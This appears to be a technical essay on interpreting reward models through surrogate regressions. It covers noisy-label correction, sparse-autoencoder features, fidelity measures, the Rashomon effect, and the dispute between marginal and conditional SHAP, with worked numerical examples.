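If the experts label one document in a hundred, each error they find is counted a hundred times to account for errors in the documents they did not read. Ỹ equals Y when averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn. This holds even if the machine's errors follow a pattern, because it depends only on the random sampling.

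However, the method corrects labels that are the outcome of a regression. In a surrogate for a reward model, the noisy labels are the predictors, and the outcome is a score that the researcher knows exactly. Replacing the labels with Ỹ would not work, because the corrections add a lot of noise, and noise in a predictor flattens its slope.

For a linear surrogate, the same idea applies to the variances and covariances from which least squares computes the coefficients. In the example with λ = 0.44, the machine-labelled differences have a variance of 0.9 and their covariance with the score gap is 0.8, so the slope is 0.89. In the hand-labelled pairs, the researcher can calculate both quantities from each set of labels. If the variance is 0.5 lower with the hand labels and the covariance is the same, the corrected variance is 0.4, the covariance stays at 0.8, and the slope is 2, the correct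 value. If the labelling model had shared a bias with the reward model, the covariance would have needed correcting too. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric study of labels produced by language models, also calls for a small validation sample whenever such labels are used as measurements in a regression.

This makes the estimates less precise, especially for rare features. If the responses differ in refusal in 5 percent of pairs, a random sample of 500 pairs contains about 25 useful ones. The researcher can sample more of the pairs that the machine flags, as long as they know each pair's probability of being sampled and weight it accordingly. It is less clear how to correct a neural-network surrogate, which has no coefficients to recompute in this way. No one appears to have published such a correction for a reward model, and Verhoeven and colleagues do not report one.

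### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

All the features described so far come from a list drawn up in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm to find the features. The goal was to explain human choices in seven preference datasets, but the step that finds the features uses neither those choices nor any reward model's scores.

An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a layer where only a few variables are active. The layer has 32 variables, called latents, and about four are nonzero for each pair. Training also rewards reconstruction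 from the first eight latents alone, which encourages a mix of broad and specific features.

Sparse autoencoders usually set negative values to zero. Movva and colleagues kept them, so that a positive value means the first response has more of a feature and a negative value means the second does. With the usual design, the autoencoder tended to learn each feature twice, once for each direction.

To describe each latent in words, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values of the latent and asked what distinguished the responses, collecting five candidate descriptions this way. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then judged for 300 other pairs which response fitted each description better, if either did. The researchers kept the description whose judgements correlated best with the latent, and dropped the latent if the correlation was not significant after correcting for the number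 of features tested. On average, 19.6 of the 32 latents passed. The same procedure produced only 4.9 usable features from principal components, a standard way of summarising data with fewer variables.

The descriptions are still rough. The average correlation was 0.33, and with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A heading such as "refuses user's request" therefore only partly describes the latent whose regression coefficient is listed under it. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

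In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability, a feature few people would have thought to list, had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than the alternatives at equal length. Examples helped explain this result, because sustainability had little to do with the question in them. For instance, a user who wanted ideas for a formal outfit got advice about renting or buying second-hand.

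Some annotators in that dataset had explained their choices in writing. The autoencoder had not used these explanations, so they provided a check on its features. A language model judged that 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33 percent matched at least one of four random inactive features.

To see how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the human choices and compared the result with a reward model trained on each dataset. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They plot results for five of the seven datasets:

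| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | Autoencoder features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average, the features achieve 67 percent of the reward model's gain in predicting people's choices, and 84 percent of the gain from the full embeddings. This does not mean that they account for 67 percent of the reward model's behaviour, which would have to be measured with a regression on its scores.

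On HH-RLHF, most of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embeddings achieve only about half of the reward model's gain. One reason may be that the embeddings represent only the response, not the prompt. Adding terms that combine the two raised the embeddings' AUC on this dataset from 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers also doubt that embeddings capture whether an answer is correct, and they removed questions with objective answers, such as math and coding, from all seven datasets.

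### An attempt to reproduce the features

Movva and colleagues tested whether their features were stable on HH-RLHF by changing the embedding model and by retraining from a different random starting point. For each feature, they looked for the most similar description in the other run, and the examples they print are close. But this search returns a match even when no description is similar, and they ran the test on only one dataset.

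Verhoeven and colleagues had less success with PRISM and Community Alignment, which Movva and colleagues had also analysed. They used the same autoencoder design and took the embeddings from Llama-3.2-1B, the language model from which they had trained their reward models. They also tried several other embedding models and settings, but found the published features difficult to reproduce in every case. Many latents were strongly correlated with one another and received nearly identical descriptions.

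A second training objective was added to get more distinct features. It required the latents to also predict whether a pair was easy, hard or somewhere in between for the reward models, before and after they trained on it. Even so, at least seven of the descriptions for Community Alignment are about prose versus lists, including "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" and "written as continuous prose, not a list". The second objective also makes the features less independent as evidence, because training selects them partly for separating easy pairs from hard ones.

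Both teams' lists for Community Alignment include sustainability, luxury, technology and time management, so the broad themes seem more stable than the exact set of features. The lists may differ partly because of how the teams ordered the responses. Movva and colleagues put the two responses in random order, while Verhoeven and colleagues always subtracted the rejected response from the chosen one. In each of Verhoeven and colleagues' two datasets, one latent has the same sign in every pair. This latent works like a constant and may just record the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

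Features can also come from inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. *SparseRM* (2025) computes its preference score from the latents of an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2. Unlike features from a separate embedding model, these features are used to calculate the score. But both papers build new reward models, so their features do not explain one that is already in use. The descriptions also still come from a language model and can be wrong.

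## Fitting the surrogate and measuring its fidelity

With the features in hand, the researcher has to choose a type of regression and check how closely it reproduces the reward model's output.

### Linear regression, boosted trees and neural networks

A linear regression is easy to read from its coefficients, and least squares always gives the same coefficients on the same data. However, an extra word has the same effect in a response of 20 words as in one of 2,000, and a refusal has the same effect on every prompt, unless the researcher adds nonlinear terms and interactions by hand. This soon becomes unmanageable, since the 84 features in Verhoeven and colleagues' study have 3,486 possible pairwise interactions.

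Boosted trees find thresholds and interactions without such help. A regression tree divides the data with yes/no questions, such as whether the length difference exceeds 40 words, and predicts the average score gap in each group. Boosting starts from a constant prediction, then repeatedly fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. If a tree splits on whether the request is harmful and then on whether the response refuses, a refusal can raise the prediction for harmful requests and lower it for others. But hundreds of trees are too many to read, and the individual splits are unstable. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a few extra pairs in the data can change which one a tree uses.

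A small neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function in between, so it can represent smooth curves and interactions. It is easy to build in the form h(f₁) − h(f₂), which keeps the sign symmetry. But training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. A neural network is also no easier to interpret than the trees.

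*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats this choice as minimising the surrogate's lack of fidelity plus a complexity penalty, whose weight depends on how much readability matters. A simpler approach is to start with a linear regression and see how much fidelity a flexible model adds.

A nonlinear surrogate can fit much better than a linear one. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models grade students' answers and calculated how well a group of graders agreed after a language model replaced one of the humans. They then fitted regressions that predicted this agreement from 33 features of the language model, the prompt and the task, and ran SHAP on the boosted trees. A linear support vector regression reached an R² of 0.43, a nonlinear version reached 0.69, and the boosted trees reached 0.73. The two nonlinear models are practically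 tied, since their results varied by about 0.04 between test sets.

### Splitting the data by prompt or user

A flexible surrogate can memorise the pairs it was fitted to, so R² has to be measured on other pairs. Choosing those test pairs at random isn't enough, because many pairs are related. In Community Alignment, users pick the best of four responses, which gives three pairs with the same chosen response. If a random 20 percent of pairs go into the test set, 96 percent of the test pairs from these trios have at least one other pair from the same trio in the fitting data.

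Siblings also share part of the score that the features can't explain. Let e be the unexplained part of each response's score, and suppose it is independent across responses with equal variance. The gap between responses 1 and 2 then contains e₁ − e₂, and the gap between responses 1 and 3 contains e₁ − e₃. These correlate at 0.5 because both contain e₁. The feature differences of the two pairs are also similar, so a surrogate that has memorised the error in one pair can partly predict the error in the other. This raises the test R² without improving the surrogate's predictions on new prompts.

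The solution is to keep all pairs from the same prompt on the same side of the split. If the features describe users, or if each user wrote several prompts, keeping all of a user's pairs together is safer.

Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's pairs together when splitting the data for their reward models, but they split by pair in their other experiments, which presumably include the surrogate. Their target for unseen pairs gives a specific reason to split by user, because it is an average over the five reward models that had not trained on the user's data. All of a user's pairs therefore share the same five models and some of the same chance variation, which a surrogate could learn through the user's metadata. This may have made its R² somewhat too high, although only a regression split by user could show by how much.

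Baumartz and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn. They do not mention keeping related rows in the same part, though many of their rows differ only in which human grader the language model replaced.

Model selection can also inflate R². If a researcher tries twenty surrogates on the test pairs and reports the best one, some of its lead is due to chance. Choosing the model class and settings therefore requires a validation set separate from the test set.

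### What R² measures

Let r be the quantity to predict, such as the score gap, z the recorded features, and ĝ(z) the surrogate's prediction. With E for the average over new pairs, R² is:

R² = 1 − E(r − ĝ(z))² / Var(r)

The error has two sources. Write m(z) for the average of r among all pairs with features z, which is the best prediction anyone could make from these features. Then:

r − ĝ(z) = (r − m(z)) + (m(z) − ĝ(z))

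Squaring this gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. Among pairs with the same z, the second bracket is constant and the first averages zero, so the product also averages zero and drops out. The average of (r − m(z))² is the variance of r among pairs with the same features, averaged over all pairs. The unexplained share is therefore:

1 − R² = [ E Var(r | z) + E(m(z) − ĝ(z))² ] / Var(r)

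The term E Var(r | z) measures missing information, the variation in reward that the features cannot express. Because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, this variation comes entirely from differences between texts that the features do not record, such as whether an answer is correct, and from errors in the features themselves. The term E(m(z) − ĝ(z))² measures fitting error, which is what the regression could have learned from the features but didn't.

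Suppose the score gaps have a variance of 4 and the surrogate has an R² of 0.55, which leaves 1.8 unexplained. If missing information accounts for 1.6 of this, no regression on these features can achieve an R² above 0.60. If it accounts for only 0.4, a better regression could reach 0.90.

Surrogates with the same features and target lack the same information, so any difference in their R² comes from fitting error. In the essay-grading study, the linear model's fitting error must have exceeded that of the boosted trees by about 30 percent of the variance. If several flexible surrogates of different kinds level off at the same R², and doubling the fitting data doesn't raise it, the fitting error is probably small. When the features are a short list of yes/no labels, many pairs will have identical features, and a researcher can estimate the missing information, Var(r | z), directly as half the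 average squared difference between the score gaps of these matching pairs. This doesn't work with dozens of continuous features, because hardly any two pairs match.

The remedy for missing information is new features or more accurate labels, and a larger network won't help. Fitting error needs more data, added interactions or another model class. Adding features can make it worse, because the regression then has more to estimate from the same number of pairs.

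Noise in the target adds to the variance a surrogate leaves unexplained, even though no feature could explain it. Verhoeven and colleagues, whose surrogates had R² values between 0.33 and 0.63, suggest noise as a possible reason for the lower values, since they could hold each pair out of only five training runs. If noise makes up 30 percent of a target's variance, no surrogate can be expected to exceed an R² of 0.70. Training more reward models would reduce the noise, and comparing averages from two separate sets of them would show how large it is.

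Fidelity can be much higher when the features suit the task. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the data, to a neural network that scores essays. The forests reached R² values of 0.81 to 0.95 across three essay prompts and two aspects of writing. The paper treats evidence of fidelity as a precondition for interpreting the features, but there is no fixed threshold at which a surrogate becomes usable.

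### Checks beyond a single R²

One check is to compare the surrogate with simpler models. A model that always predicts the average has an R² of about zero. Baumartz and colleagues got −0.002 because the fitting and test data had slightly different averages. A model that uses only length is a more demanding baseline. If it reaches an R² of 0.50 and the full set of features reaches 0.55, most of the surrogate's fidelity could come from length.

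A surrogate can also miss what makes a network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks on synthetic and real data. Some surrogates matched the networks closely but lost their advantage in predicting the real outcomes, and in several cases they did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. To check for this with a reward model, the researcher can count how often the reward model and the surrogate each rank the human-chosen response higher. If the reward model does so in 74 percent of pairs and the surrogate in 60 percent, the surrogate is missing something that helps predict human choices.

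The researcher should also check how often the surrogate and the reward model agree on which response wins. If the gaps and the predictions are jointly normal with mean zero, and the predictions are correctly scaled, the two models agree with probability:

½ + arcsin(√R²)/π

A surrogate with an R² of 0.5 then picks the same winner as the reward model in 75 percent of pairs, and one with an R² of 0.8 does so in 85 percent. Most of the disagreements are in pairs whose rewards are close.

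Overall fidelity scores can hide failures in small groups. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, cites work that calculates fidelity separately for each class when the classes are unbalanced. For a reward model, useful groups to measure separately include harmful requests, harmless requests, and pairs where only one response refuses. If those pairs make up 5 percent of the data, the surrogate could fail on all of them without much effect on the overall R².

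The average error within each group is as informative as R². Suppose refusing raises the reward by 2 points on harmful requests and lowers it by 2 points on harmless ones, and the data contain equally many of each. A linear surrogate without an interaction gives refusal a coefficient of about zero, so its predictions for refusals are 2 points too low on harmful requests and 2 points too high on harmless ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes like these, and recommends flagging the regions where it is unreliable.

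A surrogate that predicts the reward model's scores well on ordinary responses may predict them poorly on responses from a chat model trained against that reward model. For example, the chat model may write longer responses than any in the preference data. A linear surrogate's predictions keep changing with length at the same rate, while those of boosted trees stop changing with length past the last length threshold. The reward model's scores may follow neither pattern.

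Selecting responses by their reward score causes surrogate errors even when the responses look ordinary. Suppose a surrogate has an R² of 0.6 for the scores of responses to the same prompt, and that its predictions and errors are independent and normally distributed. If someone generates 16 responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, its score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The part of the score that the surrogate doesn't explain accounts for 40 percent of that lead, so the surrogate's prediction is too low by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, although its errors averaged zero before the selection. To see how much this matters, the researcher can score responses from several stages of the chat model's training and calculate the surrogate's fidelity at each stage.

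### Equal fidelity, different explanations

A surrogate that passes all these checks may still be one of many that fit about equally well. Suppose length and the number of distinct words, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.95. The score gaps have a variance of 6.5, and the best linear surrogate gives each feature a coefficient of 1, with an R² of 0.60. Changing the coefficients to 2 for length and 0 for distinct words adds only 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1 to the mean squared error, so R² falls to 0.585. Giving all the weight to distinct words has the same effect. Researchers using these two alternative surrogates could therefore disagree about whether the reward model rewards length and ignores vocabulary or does the reverse.

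When two features are perfectly correlated, a surrogate can use the wrong one without losing any fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, on data where x₁ always equals x₂. The explanation "1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0" matches every prediction but relies on x₁, which the model never uses. They also prove a more general result that requires only that the other features nearly determine the one left out of the explanation and that a readable model can capture the relationship.

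Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model made of readable if-then rules that used race and gender but left out earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They also built three explanations of the model, each a set of rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

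| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations had almost the same fidelity, but the share of students who trusted the model ranged from 10 to 88 percent, depending on which features the explanations named. The students had been told that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten students per row, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. When six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, only one trusted it.

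Lakkaraju and Bastani produced the misleading explanations on purpose, with an algorithm that could exclude some features and favoured others. A researcher explaining a reward model can produce similarly misleading explanations by accident through the choice of features. If the features include sentence count and number of distinct words but not length, the surrogate can have high fidelity without showing that length matters.

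Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for the existence of many different but equally accurate models. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as the models whose loss falls within a chosen tolerance, preferably measured on data not used for training. Attributions can differ widely between models in such a set. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) trained ten models per dataset with nearly identical accuracy and ranked the features by SHAP. One of 20 features ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

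### Reporting the spread of attributions

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose measuring how much a whole class of models relies on a feature, not just one fitted model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes this as calculating the feature's importance for every model in the Rashomon set and reporting the range. It also lists later methods that show the full distribution or add confidence intervals.

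For a reward model, a researcher can approximate this by refitting the surrogate with different random seeds, resampled prompts and several model classes, and keeping the surrogates whose held-out R² is within, say, 0.02 of the best. The researcher then calculates attributions for each one and reports their range. If length always ranks first and its mean absolute SHAP value stays between 0.4 and 0.5, the result does not depend on which of these surrogates is used. If a feature's value ranges from 0 to 0.4, reporting a single figure would be misleading.

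Some of the spread may come from SHAP itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background samples or random seeds can change the attributions even when the model and input stay the same. Repeating SHAP on one fixed surrogate measures this variation.

Refitting with new seeds can also change a conclusion. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), a study of model explanations in multi-year field trials, repeated its SHAP weighting with five seeds and reported means and standard deviations. The order of the two effects it compared held for 2020 to 2024 but reversed for 2019.

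A narrow spread across seeds is still weak evidence, because the same fitting procedure tends to find similar solutions each time. Removing a feature and refitting is more informative. In the example with length and distinct words, removing length lowers R² by at most 0.015, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two the reward model responds to. Their combined weight is much more certain, because the coefficients add up to 2 in all three surrogates, and the researcher can report that total for the pair.

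The features in the essay-grading study overlap even more, because they include each language model's name, family and size, and the name determines the other two. SHAP assigned more credit to model size than to any single model's name, but trees that split on names could make the same predictions with less credit for size. Baumartz and colleagues avoided this problem when they also added up the SHAP values within groups of features. They then compared model size directly with the agreement between graders and found a correlation of only 0.23, or 0.33 for ranks. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker than SHAP had suggested.

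## How SHAP divides a surrogate's prediction among features

SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. This is simple when each feature always changes the prediction by the same amount. When features interact or correlate, one feature's share depends on how the method treats the others.

### The Shapley value

The rule that SHAP takes from game theory dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley studied players who earn a payoff together, where v(S) is the payoff that a subset S of the players could earn without the rest. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the increase in the payoff at the moment of joining. That amount depends on who joined earlier, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. With M players, player j receives:

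φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in S join before j.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties listed in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). The credits add up to the full payoff (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same credit (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy player). If a game is the sum of two other games, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in those two (linearity).

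*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", after Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied Shapley values to predictions. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the prediction satisfies a slightly different set of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

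The formula still needs a payoff v(S) for every subset S of features. A surrogate needs a value for every input, so it can't make a prediction for "a long response, compliance unknown". SHAP therefore fixes the known features at their actual values, fills in the others from data, and averages the surrogate's predictions. This makes v the average prediction when no features are known and the prediction being explained when all of them are. The uniqueness proofs take v as given, so they do not determine how to fill in the unknown features.

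### An example with two features

Suppose a surrogate predicts the score of a single response as g = L + 2C + LC. L is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and C is 1 if the response complies with the request and 0 if it doesn't. In the data, L and C are independent and each equals 1 half the time. For a long, compliant response, the payoffs are:

| Known features | Predictions to average | v |
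|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.75 |
| L = 1 | 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| C = 1 | 2, 4 | 3 |
| L = 1 and C = 1 | 4 | 4 |

Length raises the payoff from 1.75 to 2.5 if it comes first, a gain of 0.75, and from 3 to 4 if it comes second, a gain of 1. Its SHAP value is the average of these gains, 0.875. Compliance gains 1.25 when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1.375. The two SHAP values add up to 2.25, the difference between the average prediction of 1.75 and this prediction of 4.

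Linearity also gives this result. The term L equals 1 for this response and 0.5 on average, so it adds 0.5 to length's SHAP value. Likewise, 2C adds 1 to compliance's SHAP value. The product LC equals 1 here and 0.25 on average, and by symmetry the two features split the difference of 0.75 equally. Each therefore gets another 0.375, but the SHAP values alone do not show that this part came from an interaction.

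The same surrogate gives these values for all four kinds of response:

| Response | Prediction | SHAP value of length | SHAP value of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, compliant | 4 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| Short, compliant | 2 | −0.875 | 1.125 |
| Long, non-compliant | 1 | 0.625 | −1.375 |
| Short, non-compliant | 0 | −0.625 | −1.125 |

A feature with the value 0 still gets credit or blame, because SHAP compares it with the average. The amount depends on the background sample. Suppose the surrogate stays the same, but 90 percent of the background responses comply instead of half. The average prediction is then 2.75. The SHAP value of compliance in a long, compliant response falls from 1.375 to 0.275 because compliance is now ordinary. In a long, non-compliant response, it falls from −1.375 to −2.475 because non-compliance is now unusual.

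SHAP can give different amounts of credit to two features with identical roles in a model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that a value far from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction than a value close to it. For a reward model, a small SHAP value for compliance may therefore only reflect that nearly every response in the background sample complies.

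### Marginal and conditional SHAP

In the example, a response's length is independent of whether it complies. Features of real responses are usually correlated, and in that case there are two ways to fill in the unknown ones.

Suppose the surrogate is g = 2C, and half the responses in the data are long and compliant (L = C = 1) while the other half are short and non-compliant (L = C = 0). The average prediction is 1, and a long, compliant response gets a prediction of 2.

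Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from the whole background sample, regardless of the known ones. If only L = 1 is known, C is still 1 half the time, so the average prediction remains 1. Knowing length never changes the average prediction, so length gets 0 and compliance gets the full 1 point.

Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features only from responses that match the known ones. All long responses in the data comply, so knowing that L = 1 raises the average prediction to 2. Whichever feature comes first gets the full point, and the second gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives length and compliance 0.5 each, although the surrogate does not use length.

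Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, but to make the calculation practical they treat the features as independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Much of the later dispute is about whether the marginal average is an error to correct or the right definition.

### The dispute over the two versions

Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S, which under squared error is the conditional average. For example, if all long responses in the data comply, someone who knows only that a response is long should expect the prediction for a compliant response. They warn that ignoring the correlation between features can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model.

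Janzing and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by treating a model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Someone can enter L = 1 without changing C, even if the two always go together in the world, and marginal SHAP measures the effect of doing so. Their example, which has the same structure as g = 2C, shows that conditional SHAP can credit an input that the model ignores. The dummy property does not prevent this, because it applies to the payoffs v and not to the model. For g = 2C, length changes the conditional payoff because it carries information about compliance.

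Critics object that marginal SHAP relies on predictions for feature combinations that never occur, such as a long, non-compliant response in this example. A model's predictions for such inputs may be arbitrary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which version to use depends on the purpose. Their first example is a bank's loan model. Rejected applicants want to know what would change the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal SHAP. This is close to true by definition, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression removes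 exactly its marginal SHAP value. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests have the same weakness, because they measure errors against a formula for linear models that is itself the marginal SHAP value.

The second example is about finding genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those measurements, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one of several correlated features. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped but that were correlated with genes it had kept.

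The researchers also spread credit among correlated features by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that tends to share weight among such features, and using marginal SHAP. This worked about as well as conditional SHAP and took seconds, while the calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third option, which uses assumptions about why the features correlate. Suppose g = 2L, again with L always equal to C. If complying makes responses long, compliance gets half the credit because it affects the prediction through length. If some third factor causes both compliance and length, the causal values equal the marginal ones, and length gets all the credit. The researcher has to know which of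 these is true and cannot tell from the correlation alone.

### Linear surrogates

For a linear surrogate, marginal SHAP adds very little to the coefficients. Let g = b + Σ βₖxₖ, and let μₖ be the average of feature k. When feature j is unknown, its term is worth βⱼμⱼ on average, and when it is known, the term is worth βⱼxⱼ. The difference is the same whichever other features are known, so averaging over orders changes nothing:

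φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The baseline is b + Σ βₖμₖ, the prediction for a response with average features. SHAP has only centred each feature on its average.

Revel and colleagues found a coefficient of 2.09 for harmlessness on HH-RLHF. About 92 percent of the texts had the harmless label, so a harmless text has a SHAP value of 2.09 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.17, and a harmful one has −1.92. The difference between these values is the coefficient, 2.09. Anyone who fits a linear surrogate can therefore report the coefficients and skip marginal SHAP, unless the aim is to explain individual responses or to weight each coefficient by how much its feature varies.

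Conditional SHAP does change the picture. Suppose two features are jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. If only x₁ is known, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁. Putting this into the formula for two features gives:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The second term moves credit between the features, and it vanishes when ρ = 0. The two versions then agree.

### Explaining a surrogate or a reward model

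The dispute concerns a model whose inputs are the features. A surrogate is used to explain a different model, the reward model, and this changes the arguments for each version of SHAP.

Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal SHAP holds for the surrogate because a researcher can set its inputs to any values, but it does not extend to the reward model, which has no input for length or compliance. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to every long response and ignores compliance. If L always equals C in the data, the surrogate g = 2C reproduces its scores perfectly. Marginal SHAP then gives all the credit to compliance, which correctly describes the surrogate even though the reward model's scores depend only on length.

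Marginal SHAP can also depend on the surrogate's predictions for kinds of responses that never occur in the data. Suppose the surrogate were g = 2C + 10·L(1 − C) instead. The new term is zero whenever L = C, so predictions on the data don't change. But marginal SHAP also averages over long, non-compliant responses, for which this surrogate predicts 10. For a long, compliant response, length now gets 2.5 and compliance −1.5. A flexible surrogate, such as a neural network, can easily behave this way in regions without data, and this would not show up in its R² on held-out responses.

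Conditional SHAP gives 0.5 to each feature for both surrogates, because it uses only predictions for combinations that occur in the data. It also has a direct connection to the reward model. If a surrogate has no fitting error, its prediction for features z is m(z), the average of the reward model's output r among cases with those features. Averaging m(z) over all cases that share the known features z_S gives:

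E[ m(z) | z_S ] = E[ r | z_S ]

The payoff no longer includes the surrogate, so any surrogate without fitting error would give the same conditional SHAP values. These values describe how the reward model's average score differs between responses with different known features.

The example of length and number of distinct words, which had a correlation of 0.95, shows the difference between the two versions. Three surrogates had nearly the same fidelity but different coefficients. For a case in which both features are one standard deviation above average, the SHAP values are:

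| Coefficients (length, distinct words) | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.05, 0.95 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.95, 1.05 |

Conditional SHAP values are almost the same for all three surrogates because the features are correlated. If the reward model responds only to length, a conditional value of about 1 for distinct words is misleading. It means that responses with many distinct words score higher on average, not that adding distinct words would raise the score.

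Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that is not an input to the surrogate. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the SHAP calculation, it got credit because it correlates with the model's inputs, and the other features became less important. Adding a near-duplicate of length to the calculation for a surrogate would likewise reduce length's conditional credit, even without refitting the surrogate.

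A surrogate study resembles the gene example more than the loan example, since the researcher cares about the reward model rather than the fitted regression. This favors conditional SHAP, or a surrogate that shares weight among correlated features. Calculating both versions of SHAP is safer when feasible, because a large difference between them shows which attributions depend on how correlated features are treated. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the SHAP values within groups of dependent features. In the table, length and distinct words together get 2 points in every row under either version.

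### Estimating SHAP values

A set of M features has 2^M subsets. For the 84 features in Verhoeven and colleagues' study, that is about 2 × 10²⁵, and each subset needs its own average over the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating exact SHAP values is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every kind of model. Software either samples subsets or takes advantage of the surrogate's structure.

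Permutation sampling follows the definition most closely. The algorithm picks a random order of the features and a random row from the background sample. Following that order, it replaces the row's values one at a time with the values from the response being explained. After each replacement, it credits the change in the prediction to the feature just replaced. Each feature's average credit over many orders and rows approaches its marginal SHAP value.

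In the first example, suppose the background row is a short, non-compliant response. Changing length first takes the prediction from 0 to 1, and changing compliance then takes it from 1 to 4. In the other order, the prediction goes from 0 to 2 and then to 4. Averaged over the two orders, length contributes 1.5 and compliance contributes 2.5. Averaging these contributions over all four possible background rows gives exactly 0.875 for length and 1.375 for compliance.

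With 84 features, each order takes 85 predictions, so 1,000 orders take 85,000 predictions per response. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

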